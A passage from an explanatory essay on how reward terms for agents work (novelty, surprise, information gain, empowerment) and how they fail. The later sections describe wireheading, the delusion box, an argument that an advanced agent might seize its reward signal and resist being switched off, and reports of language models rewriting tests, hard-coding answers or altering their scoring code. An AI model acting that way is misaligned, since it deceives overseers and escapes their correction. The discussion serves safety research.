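Researchers have recently looked for such quantities inside language models, the programs behind chatbots. They find patterns of internal activity, but finding a pattern does not show that training rewarded the model for producing it. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the closest match to a prediction error, a small set of units whose activity encodes that error. The researchers estimated the expected reward at each paragraph break in an answer by letting the model finish the answer several times, then trained a probe to read changes in this estimate from the model's internal state. A unit can track how well an answer is going without having anything to do with pleasure.

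Other studies look for something closer to good and bad feeling. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that the representations of positive emotions correlate with the model's preferences, and that artificially strengthening them changes what it prefers. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes work by Ren and colleagues, who asked models to report on conversations they had just had, some with distressed users and some about clerical chores. Larger models gave more coherent preferences, and Ren and colleagues speak of "functional pleasure and pain" while taking no position on experience. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a "pain direction" in 25 models that responds to harm aimed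 at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. *The Pain Axis* (2026) notes that no earlier study had separated pain from negative experience in general. Whether any of this could amount to real pleasure or pain depends partly on what pleasure and pain are. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that agents built on language models probably have neither if pleasure depends on how an experience feels, but may have both if it depends on one's attitude to something.

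## Writing novelty, surprise and learning as reward terms

A novelty term can depend on how often the agent has met an outcome, how well it predicted the outcome, what it learned from it, or how much control it had over it. Each gives a different formula, and the formulas can rank the options differently even in very simple choices.

Suppose four doors lead off the vacuum robot's hall. The first leads to a storeroom that the robot has visited 99 times and knows completely. The second leads to a screen that shows a new fair coin flip on every visit. The third leads to a sealed box that the robot can look into, which holds a single digit, 0 or 1, that never changes. The fourth leads to a lamp that the robot can switch on or off. The robot has never been through the last three doors, but its designer has given it a correct model of everything behind them except the digit, which it considers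 equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has a choice of action only at the lamp. None of the four places has a charging dock, so under narrow hedonism the robot would get no reward from any of them.

Six novelty terms reward the next two visits to each place as follows (first visit, then second):

| Novelty term | Storeroom | Coin screen | Sealed box | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count, 1/√N | 0.10, 0.10 | 1, 0.71 | 1, 0.71 | 1, 0.71 |
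| Surprise (bits) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Learning progress (bits) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Maximum occupancy (bits) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only information gain and learning progress reward information alone. Surprise rewards anything the agent failed to predict, even if the agent could learn nothing from it, and a visit count rewards unfamiliar places regardless of what they contain. Empowerment rewards having options. Maximum occupancy rewards variety in what the agent does and in what happens next.

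### Counting visits

The simplest novelty term keeps a count N of the visits to each place, including the current one:

r = 1/√N

With a reward of 1/√N for the Nth visit to a place, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The square root makes the reward fall at the same rate as the agent's error when it estimates something about the place by averaging noisy measurements, because the typical error of that average also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes a bonus proportional to 1/N, which falls faster, to 0.01 by the hundredth visit.

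*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) defines a place's novelty as the negative logarithm of its share of all the agent's visits, with a small allowance for places the agent has never entered. In the example, a door the robot has never opened scores 8.6 bits and the storeroom 0.01. A place's share shrinks while the robot is elsewhere, so the place slowly becomes novel again. In *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, Merrick (2010) built this recovery directly into a Lego robot, so that the novelty of a stimulus falls while the robot senses it and rises in its absence. Recovery makes sense in a home, where somebody may have moved the furniture since the robot's last visit.

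All of these need a rule for what counts as the same place. A camera almost never records the same image twice, so a robot that counted raw images would treat every image as a new place.

### Surprise and information gain

A surprise term uses the surprise of each observation, in bits, as the reward:

r = −log₂ p(o)

Here p(o) is the probability the model gave to observation o. The robot earns 1 bit for each coin flip, however many it has seen. It also earns 1 bit the first time it sees the digit in the box, and nothing after that. When observations are images or sensor readings, designers often use the size of the model's prediction error instead.

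If θ stands for one way the world might be, and p_old and p_new are the agent's beliefs before and after an observation, the reward for information gain is:

r = Σ p_new(θ) log₂ [p_new(θ) / p_old(θ)]

For the box, θ is the digit. The robot's belief in the correct digit rises from ½ to 1, so the sum is 1 × log₂(1/½) = 1 bit. The robot gets no reward from the screen, because it already knows the coin is fair.

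The two terms are closely related. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that, on average, an ideal learner's surprise splits into two parts:

surprise = information gain + randomness that no amount of learning removes

The 1 bit of surprise from the box is all information gain, while the 1 bit from the screen is all randomness. Surprise is therefore as good a reward as information gain in environments with no randomness, and it is much easier to compute, but in other environments it also rewards noise.

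Elmoznino and colleagues treat information gain as the ideal, because it leads the agent to the true account of its environment fastest. But to calculate it, the agent would need a list of every way the world might be, and would have to update its belief in each one after every observation. This is easy when the only unknown is a single digit, but impractical in an environment as complex as a kitchen.

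### Learning progress

Learning progress avoids the list by looking only at predictions. It measures how much better the updated model would have predicted what the agent has just seen:

r = log₂ p_new(o) − log₂ p_old(o)

In the box, the probability of the observed digit rises from ½ to 1, so the progress is 1 bit. On the screen, it stays at ½, so the progress is zero.

Learning progress and information gain are equal for the four doors, but they can differ. Suppose the robot finds a bent coin and considers every degree of bias equally likely. The first toss lands heads, which has a surprise of 1 bit. The robot now gives heads a probability of ⅔, so its learning progress is log₂(⅔ ÷ ½), or 0.42 bits, but its information gain is 0.28 bits. For repeated trials like these, Elmoznino and colleagues prove that learning progress is on average at least as large as information gain. The difference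 disappears as the agent learns.

### Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has built a general theory on this idea. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, he describes a curious agent with four parts: a model of its world, an algorithm that improves the model, a reward equal to the improvement, and a separate reinforcement learner that chooses actions to earn more of that reward. In one version, the reward is:

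r = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

The history is everything the agent has done and sensed, and C is the number of bits needed to store it, counting both the model and a list of corrections to its predictions. For example, a history of a thousand alternating zeros and ones takes about 1,000 bits to store if the model hasn't learned the pattern. Once it has, a program of perhaps 30 bits can reproduce the whole history, and the agent receives a one-time reward of about 970. A history of a thousand coin flips has no pattern to learn and always takes 1,000 bits, so the agent receives no reward for it.

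Schmidhuber requires testing both models on the same history. Otherwise, a robot that moved from the coin screen to the storeroom would make fewer errors and earn a reward without having learned anything.

An agent of this kind can also earn reward by finding a pattern in old observations. The information gain formula gives no reward for this, because it assumes an ideal reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion from what it has seen. What a real agent can learn depends on how it learns. Schmidhuber gives the digits of π as an example. They look random to a program that only gathers statistics, so it earns no reward from them, but an agent that can search for short programs could find one that computes them all.

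Schmidhuber uses a world of red and blue boxes to explain how an agent could learn to seek improvements it has not yet made. Every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. The agent can learn a simple rule, to open the next unopened red box, because earlier red boxes were rewarding.

Schmidhuber's own systems approached the theory in steps. In 1990 he rewarded the agent in proportion to its model's errors, which encouraged it to seek out errors that would never shrink. In 1991 he rewarded reductions in error instead, and in 1995 a form of information gain. Between 1997 and 2002, he built agents with two competing modules that proposed small programs and bet on their results. The winner of each bet took reward from the loser, so once both modules could predict a result, neither could gain by betting on it. Testing a model on the agent's whole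 history takes longer as the history grows, so all these systems checked only part of it. Schmidhuber reports that the later ones explored better than random agents. He also presents the theory as an explanation of science, art, music and humour, but experiments in small artificial worlds cannot support such a broad claim.

### A robot on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues use learning progress as a reward for physical robots and hypothesize that it also motivates children. The reward is proportional to the recent fall in the agent's prediction errors. The agent divides its possible actions and situations into regions and tracks the errors in each separately, so that it doesn't mistake a switch to a more predictable activity for progress.

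They illustrate the effect with four activities. The agent's errors stay high in one and low in another, so it ignores both. In the third, its errors fall quickly from the start, so it begins there. When that progress levels off, it switches to the fourth, where its errors have begun to fall. The agent thus prefers activities of intermediate difficulty, although the formula doesn't measure difficulty. The reward can also come late. If the robot compares its errors from one visit to the next, it receives the one-bit reward for the sealed box on the second visit, when its error drops from 1 bit to 0.

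In the Playground Experiment, a four-legged robot lay on a baby's play mat with a toy elephant to bite, a hanging toy to hit, and a second robot that imitated its sounds. The first robot could turn its head, move its mouth and leg, and make noises, but it didn't know at first what these actions did. It typically began by moving at random, then tried many kinds of actions on the objects, and finally matched particular actions to particular objects. It learned to push and grasp things and to hold simple vocal exchanges. The order varied between runs, and some robots went through stages in reverse. Nobody programmed the sequence, but the designers chose the toys and the movements, which determined what the robot could learn. The similarity to infant development is suggestive, but it doesn't show that infants use the same reward.

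### Empowerment

The remaining two terms reward what the agent can do, or how varied its behaviour is, instead of what it finds out. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew keeps an option open. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, measures such options by how much information the agent's actions could send to its own sensors:

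E(s) = the maximum, over all ways of choosing A, of I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action in state s, S′ is what it senses next, and I(A; S′) is the number of bits that S′ reveals about A. If the result of every action is certain, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. The lamp has two, so it scores 1 bit. A dimmer with eight settings would score 3 bits, but only 1 if the robot's camera could just tell light from dark. If the switch did the opposite of what the robot wanted one time in ten, the lamp would score about 0.53 bits. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that empowerment is zero wherever every action leads to the same next state. The coin screen also scores zero, because the robot's actions don't affect what it shows.

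The maximum only scores a state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) stresses that it does not predict what anyone will do there. The robot earns its bit for being near the lamp even if it never touches the switch. Klyubin and colleagues' definition also allows sequences of several actions, so a state gets credit for options that take a few moves to reach. The calculation is slow, and *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) reports that practical systems often have to approximate it.

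Empowerment fails the familiarity test, since the agent gets as much reward from the lamp on the thousandth visit as on the first. It still counts as a novelty term because it depends on what the agent can change. Salge and colleagues say that its purpose is not exploration. It gives a robot with plenty of control in one corner of the flat no reason to look at the rest, but it does give the robot a reason to stay alive, because a dead agent has no influence and scores zero.

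### Maximum occupancy

An empowered agent may leave its options unused. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, reward the agent for using them. Under their maximum occupancy principle, each step earns:

r = −α log π(a|s) − β log p(s′|s, a)

The first part is large when the agent takes an action a that its policy π makes improbable. The second is large when the action has an improbable result. The weights α and β set the balance between the two. The table sets both weights to 1 and uses base-2 logarithms. At the lamp, a robot that chooses on and off equally often earns 1 bit per visit, while one that always chooses on earns nothing. At the screen, the robot earns 1 bit through the second part, and would earn nothing if β were zero. For the box, the table uses the robot's own estimate of p. In the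 original theory, p is the true probability, so the robot would earn nothing for a digit that never changes, even on the first visit.

The principle reverses the usual relation between pleasure and exploration. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes it as treating rewarding states as a means of staying alive to explore. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a simulated arena of four rooms, each with food in one corner. Every step used a unit of energy, and an agent with no energy could not move again. An agent rewarded only for varied actions (α = 1, β = 0) stored up energy and visited all four rooms. When its energy ran low, it went straight to the food with little or no variation. An agent rewarded for eating survived equally well but spent most of its time near one food source, and an agent that moved at random soon died.

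The experiment shows that purposeful eating can arise without any reward for food. But the rules of the arena account for much of this behavior, since they make food the only way to keep acting. The food-seeking agent's narrow range isn't a failure, because its reward did not depend on seeing the other rooms. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the method to agents that cannot observe everything. These agents also alternate between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and on what they believe about their surroundings.

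A small change to the formula removes the preference for having many options. Some algorithms measure variety relative to a default policy, such as choosing at random among all available actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that this subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions from the reward. The robot then earns at most 1 − 1 = 0 bits from the lamp, no more than in a room where it can do only one thing.

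### Estimates for large systems

A robot that sees through a camera cannot list its states or count its visits to them, so three widely used methods replace the exact quantities with the errors of neural networks.

Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module in 2017. It first compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called features. The compressing network learns by helping a second network to guess, from the features before and after a move, which action the agent took. This training favours details that reveal the agent's own influence, and gives no reason to keep the rest. A third network then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The reward is proportional to its squared error:

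r ∝ ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

In the four-door example, an ideal version of the module would ignore the coin flips and the digit in the box because neither reveals anything about the robot's actions, even though the digit is the only thing the robot has left to learn. It would reward the lamp until the third network could predict it. The module thus rewards changes that the agent can influence but cannot yet predict.

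Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, comes closer to counting visits. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list for the observations the agent meets. The reward is the second network's error, which is high for unfamiliar observations and falls as the agent sees similar ones. The random network always gives the same output for the same image, so the second network can learn the outputs for heads and for tails, and the coin screen soon stops producing reward. A screen that kept showing new images could keep producing reward for much longer.

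The third method trains several models on the same experience, from different starting weights, and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. After training on enough coin flips, all the models should predict the same even odds, so the agent gets no reward for watching the screen. Their predictions about the digit can disagree until the robot looks into the box. Disagreement therefore approximates information gain, provided the models' predictions differ on what they have not been trained on. If they all make the same wrong prediction, the method gives the agent no reward for checking it.

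### Curiosity from in-context learning

Measuring learning progress in a neural network takes a lot of computation, because it means retraining the model after each observation to see how much it improved. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether in-context learning could avoid this retraining. Large sequence models, including language models, predict better when their input contains relevant examples, even though their weights don't change. A program can therefore compare the model's predictions with and without a given observation in its input.

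Their new reward adds up how much the current observation improves the prediction of each later one. If the robot will look into the box again, its first look earns 1 bit, because without it the model would give the digit seen on the second look a probability of only ½. The second look earns nothing, because the first already revealed the digit. If the robot never looks again, the first look also earns nothing, because no later prediction depends on it. The reward therefore tends to underestimate information gain, but the error shrinks as more observations follow.

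However, Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions can match information gain in every environment. Their own reward can fail when the agent moves around. If the robot's wheels sometimes slip, seeing that it has reached the kitchen helps it predict that the dock comes next, even if it knows the layout perfectly. The robot then earns a reward for the observation although it has learned nothing about how the flat works.

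This problem disappears when each trial is independent of where the last one left the agent, as in many scientific experiments. Elmoznino and colleagues tested three such cases: estimating an unknown function from noisy readings, breaking the secret code in the game Mastermind, and discovering how potions transform stones in the game Alchemy. In Mastermind without noise, training on surprise worked about as well as training on the task itself. In the noisy version of each problem, agents trained on surprise did worse than agents that acted at random. In the function problem, their estimates got worse during training even as they collected more surprise. Agents trained on learning progress or the new reward still did well.

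So a sequence model can supply a usable curiosity signal for choosing experiments, but the proof rules out an exact one for a robot in a flat. The researchers also note that they trained their sequence models on randomly chosen actions, and that such models may predict less well once a curious agent chooses its own. They add that the rewards can be given only at the end of a run.

### Six rewards in generated worlds

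The best reward term for exploration depends on the goal of exploring. Gruaz and colleagues compared six terms in simulated worlds of 100 states, made of branching corridors and, in the main experiments, four rooms. Some worlds had a "sink" room, which was easy to enter because 50 extra one-way connections led to it. Others had either a "source" room, with 50 extra connections leading out, or a room where actions moved the agent to a random neighbouring state. Mixed worlds had one of each of these three rooms and one ordinary room, and neutral worlds had only ordinary rooms.

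The agents began with no knowledge of their world, built a model by counting what followed each action, and updated their plans after every step. The first five sought novelty (measured by share of visits), surprise, information gain, empowerment and maximum occupancy, respectively. The sixth sought states that are easy to reach from the current state but hard from elsewhere, which draws an agent through bottlenecks. After 2,000 steps in each of 50 worlds of every type, the researchers measured how many states the agent had missed, how accurate its model was, and how evenly it had spread its visits.

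Across 135 further variants of these worlds, information gain did best on average at finding every state and at building an accurate model, and novelty did best at spreading visits evenly. The latter result follows partly from how this novelty term is defined, because its average reward over a long run is the entropy of the agent's visits, which is highest when the visits are even.

The ranking of the rewards could change with the shape of the world. In worlds with a sink room, novelty was also the fastest way to find every state, because agents seeking surprise or information gain tried every action and kept falling into the sink. In worlds with a source room, novelty-seekers built poorer models because they avoided returning to that room, even though they had not tried many of its exits. In a set of worlds that differed only in the amount of branching, novelty was among the best rewards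 for finding states when they lay in a line and among the worst when they branched like a tree. An earlier experiment had identified novelty as the main drive of human exploration, but it used a world much like the line, so Gruaz and colleagues recommend repeating it in a branching one.

Agents seeking surprise or maximum occupancy spent much of their time in the random room. Agents seeking empowerment explored badly everywhere. An agent that knows nothing about a place expects every action there to have the same range of results, so it calculates that it has no control and stays away. An empowerment agent that had a correct model from the start spent most of its time in the source room, where it had the most options.

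An equal mix of novelty and information gain came close to the best score on all three measures in nearly every type of world. The researchers also hid a conventional reward in the worlds and timed how long the agents took to reach it. Information gain did best when the hidden reward was present from the start, or when it appeared late and the agent learned its location. Novelty did best when it appeared late and unannounced. A mix of three parts information gain to one part novelty did nearly as well as the best reward term in each of the three cases.

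The study also suggests that an animal's curiosity would be hard to identify from its brain activity. The researchers calculated all six rewards for an agent that was moving at random and still learning. Surprise, information gain and maximum occupancy had correlations of at least 0.87 with one another. A brain signal that matched one would probably match the other two, even though agents that pursue different ones end up in different rooms.

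All these agents had perfect memory and a world small enough to store in a table. Gruaz and colleagues tuned how randomly each agent acted for each type of world and each measure. They leave open how the ranking would change for agents that have less memory or cannot plan with a model.

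## How a pleasure term can be satisfied without useful behaviour

An agent can collect the reward from a pleasure term without producing the outcome its designer wanted. It can also collect all the reward the term offers and then have no reason to do anything more. For example, a vacuum robot might learn to trip the sensor on its dock to get the reward, or it might sit on the dock with a full battery instead of cleaning.

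### Taking over the signal

Wireheading means raising the reward signal directly. The name comes from an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They implanted electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the rats kept switching it on and forgot to eat and sleep.

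A machine that predicts which actions bring reward could learn to get the reward without doing anything useful. Suppose a robot's dock has a metal contact that closes when the robot rolls on, and the closed contact sends a reward of 1 to the learning program. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the inner reward, which the environment assigns, from the observed reward, which reaches the agent. If the robot jams the contact shut, the observed reward is 1 whatever the inner reward is.

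For the first thousand trips the two rewards never differ, so the robot's experience equally supports the predictions that reward follows docking and that reward follows a closed contact. A robot that plans with a model of the world could notice that these predictions differ when a coin is wedged into the contact, and trying the coin takes only a few seconds. If the robot then receives a reward of 1, it has found a way to earn 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is worth 10 points, while docking once every ten steps is worth about 1.5.

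Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made this argument about advanced agents in 2022. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains it with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The box removes the problem of defining a good outcome, but a camera must still read the display and pass the number to the agent. Ordinary training doesn't show the agent whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera reads. The agent could find out by holding a slip of paper marked "1" in front of the camera.

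The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about where its reward comes from, plans rationally under uncertainty, has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended, and loses little by testing its hypotheses. It must also be able to gain lasting control of the signal, even against people trying to stop it. A vacuum robot meets almost none of these conditions. Cohen and Hutter conclude in an article for The Decoder that deploying an agent that met them all would probably be incompatible with human survival. Such an agent would gain by keeping its signal at the maximum for as long as possible, and people might prevent this by switching it off.

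### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At every step the agent acts on the world and also writes a small program for the box, which can change what the agent observes. They compared four idealised agents with unlimited computing power:

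| Agent | What earns reward | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal in its observations | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible accounts of the environment | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, and leaves the rest of its view untouched. It will do this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be that confidence and r̄ the reward it expects without using the box. Ring and Orseau compare a pessimistic estimate for using the box (1 if it exists, nothing if it doesn't) with an optimistic one for ignoring it (r̄ if it exists, 1 if it doesn't). Using it is better when:

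P > P × r̄ + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. It would probably start sooner, since trying to use a box that doesn't exist would rarely lose the agent all its reward.

The goal-seeking agent receives its reward once, and the reward halves with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes five steps, success is worth 1/32. Using the box to fake the right observation takes one step and is worth 1/2 if it works, so the agent will choose the box even if it estimates only slightly more than a 1 in 16 chance that the box will work. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to show itself a sequence it can predict perfectly, so its observations no longer reflect the world.

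The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from a sequence it wrote itself, because watching that sequence cannot rule out any hypothesis about the world outside the box. To learn more, it has to observe that world. Its reward is a form of surprise, which is a novelty term. Surprise and information gain coincide here because the environments in this argument are deterministic programs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that the agent may prefer the world to the box if the box cannot produce truly random observations. Such observations would keep surprising the agent without teaching it anything.

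Ring and Orseau call their reasoning "arguments", and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments about the three agents that use the box are not complete proofs. The claim about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly applies only to a version that already knows its environment, though Ring and Orseau expect the version that has to learn it to behave similarly.

An agent that wireheads can still act to protect itself. Ring and Orseau also considered worlds that can overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only replacement program would set the reward to 0, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. It has faked only its reward, so it can still notice threats and respond to them. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have replaced their whole view of the world, so they must choose between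 maintaining the delusion and watching for danger. The knowledge-seeking agent must also survive, but it gains nothing from survival alone.

### Designs that remove the incentive

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function itself from tampering with the information it receives. They illustrate the first with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One square controls the reward for each rock and another the reward for each diamond, and stepping on either switches its value between −1 and +1. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks. A user standing on another square corrects the settings if the agent passes by.

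An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything. To prevent this, Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function. The agent then maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θ_now) instead of the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ), where θₜ denotes the settings at step t. It gains nothing by raising the value of a rock tomorrow, because it scores tomorrow's rocks at today's value.

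An agent that expects to obey the corrected settings later has a reason to protect its current ones, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent loses this reason if it plans as though it will always follow its current settings. It then neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it gathers diamonds as intended. The result assumes that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on later settings. The first assumption fails if other agents can read the settings, since the agent might then change them to convince others that it will cooperate.

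Another design treats the user's true wishes as unknown and uses the user's corrections as evidence about them. Under similar assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence that evidence is to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, although Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

An agent can earn reward by tampering with its observations. Suppose an agent sees only four squares at a time and can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. It earns the most by covering its whole view with pictures and walking to the goal area. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes computing the reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures does not believe the diamonds are real, so it receives no reward for them.

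The remedy works only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. The model must also be accurate, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an inaccurate model causes simpler disasters anyway, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. None of these designs helps with choosing a good reward.

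The effect of tampering also depends on where the sensors are. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, covering it deprives the agent of information it needs. The agent can tamper with a reward signal that arrives along a separate wire, as it does from the robot's dock, without losing that information.

### Whether a trained agent wants its reward

These arguments apply to agents that choose actions by predicting their reward signal, but training with reward does not necessarily produce such agents. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever internal processes led to it during training. The trained agent may therefore seek docks or clean floors without considering the reward signal.

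The simple vacuum robot that learns by updating value estimates fits Turner's description. It has never jammed the contact, so its value estimate for that situation is still 0, and it heads for the dock. But if it jams the contact by accident, the prediction error is +1, the estimate rises, and the robot begins to repeat the action. Turner's point is therefore that an agent trained by reward need not want reward, which does not rule out wireheading in an agent that is still learning and finds the opportunity by accident.

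People are a partial precedent for agents that could get pleasure without useful behaviour. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience they liked, and many people say they would refuse to be connected to it. Hibbard explains such refusals by what a person cares about now, such as health and relationships. But a refusal in a thought experiment is weak evidence about behaviour. It may partly reflect attachment to a familiar life, and some people do become addicted to drugs.

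Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI that learned like a brain might behave, argues that a learned agent may or may not wirehead. The agent judges a plan by the values it has at the time. It can understand that a plan would raise its reward and still dislike the plan, as people do when they decline an addictive drug. An agent that had learned to value the reward itself would choose the plan. On this view, whether an agent wireheads depends on which features of its experience it has credited for past rewards, and the reward function alone does not determine that.

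In experiments in 2025 and 2026, language models doing programming tasks sometimes rewrote the tests, hard-coded the expected answers or altered the code that computes their score. Altering the scoring code is tampering with the reward function, while hard-coding answers exploits the function without changing it. Both show that a model may put a measured result ahead of the task. The motive is less clear, because a model that had only learned to make tests pass would behave the same way as one that valued its score. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to offer a high score through a method unlike any the model had practised in training.

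### Stopping when the need is met

Once an agent with a drive reaches its setpoint, the most reward it can get from then on is 0, and it gets that by staying there. When a cleaning robot's battery is full, driving into the hall drains the charge and lowers the reward, and cleaning adds nothing, so the robot never leaves a dock that always keeps its battery full.

Animals rarely stop for long, because their bodies use energy even at rest and their needs return. An agent whose needs are met in different places has more reason to move about. It may also act early if it expects a shortage, as the rats did when they learned to warm themselves before an injection of alcohol. But the vacuum robot still has no reason to clean unless cleaning serves one of its needs.

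Stopping and wireheading can look the same from outside. A robot that has learned to make its battery gauge read "full" has no measured need, so it sits as still as a robot whose battery really is full. The robot with the accurate gauge moves again when its charge falls, but the other stays still until its battery runs out. While both are still, the owner can tell them apart only by checking the gauge against the actual charge.

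### The dark room

Critics have raised a similar objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a theory of the brain that does not use reward. According to the principle, roughly, living things act to keep their surprise low. The critics ask why, in that case, animals don't find a dark, unchanging room and stay in it. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

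Their reply is that surprise depends on an animal's model of the world, and that evolution has given animals models in which they eat, stay warm and move around. A dark room has little to surprise the eyes, but starving there would be very surprising to an animal that expects to be fed. Suppose ordinary life outdoors carries 3 bits of surprise an hour, and the animal's model gives severe hunger a probability of 1 in 1,000, or about 10 bits of surprise. Once hunger sets in, leaving the room is less surprising than staying.

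The reply works only if the animal's expectation of food stays fixed. If the animal could learn to expect hunger, hunger would stop being surprising and the room would become attractive again. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent has no such fixed expectations, and it does retreat into a predictable sequence. An expectation that experience cannot revise works much like a setpoint. A contributor to the online discussion *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* describes the theory as encoding an agent's preferences in its prior expectations.

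So the reply explains why a hungry animal leaves the room, but not why an animal would leave a dark room that was warm and stocked with food. It would leave that room only if its model included an expectation of varied surroundings, and the designer of an artificial agent based on this principle would have to build that expectation in.

### Language models with a target level

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can stop at the right level. The tests were a series of text-only tasks for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps per task. At each step, it saw the full history of its actions and rewards and replied with how much to consume.

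In the simplest task, each model had to keep one level near a target. Consumption raised the level, random changes moved it up or down, and each unit consumed earned 1 point. If the level strayed more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of difference. Both models mostly kept the level near the target, and they correctly consumed nothing when it was too high.

With two independent quantities, both models often drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets of 100 for 41 steps, then began to overconsume one and ended 227 units above its target. In another, it raised its consumption of one quantity by about 5 units at a time. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units and that quantity was 10,984 units above target, so it gained 325 points for consumption and lost 109,840 for the excess.

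In another task, which had no upper limit, the model had 10 units to divide between two totals at each step. Each unit added to a total earned less than the one before, and the model lost points if the totals became unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave nearly everything to the first total from the eighth step onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the totals improved performance but did not prevent such failures.

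Pihlakas and Kuriakose stress that this was not reward hacking, because the behaviour the task asked for would also have earned the most reward. They suggest that the models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions or fall back on a habit of maximising, but they do not claim to know the mechanism. They found the failures by reading the logs and published selected runs without overall scores, so the failure rate is unclear. The results also may not hold for current models.

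The models had also only read descriptions of their rewards, without being trained on them. The simulated animals of Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues did learn from a drive. They regulated two nutrients at once and had to learn to walk to do it. Together, the results suggest that describing a target in writing may be less reliable than training an agent on a reward that falls when the agent overshoots the target.

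### Whether satiation makes an agent safer

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, a post on the Alignment Forum, presents satiation as a safety property. In its example, an agent building walls reaches a point where more wall is not worth the resources, and it should then turn to its other objectives. According to the post, satiation need not make the agent lazy or careless about everything.

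A setpoint gives the agent a reason to stop accumulating, because any excess reduces its reward. Diminishing returns alone do not give it that reason. If reward grows with the logarithm of a total, for example, going from 100 to 200 units earns as much as going from 200 to 400. The agent has a reason to balance several such totals, but it always gains from having more.

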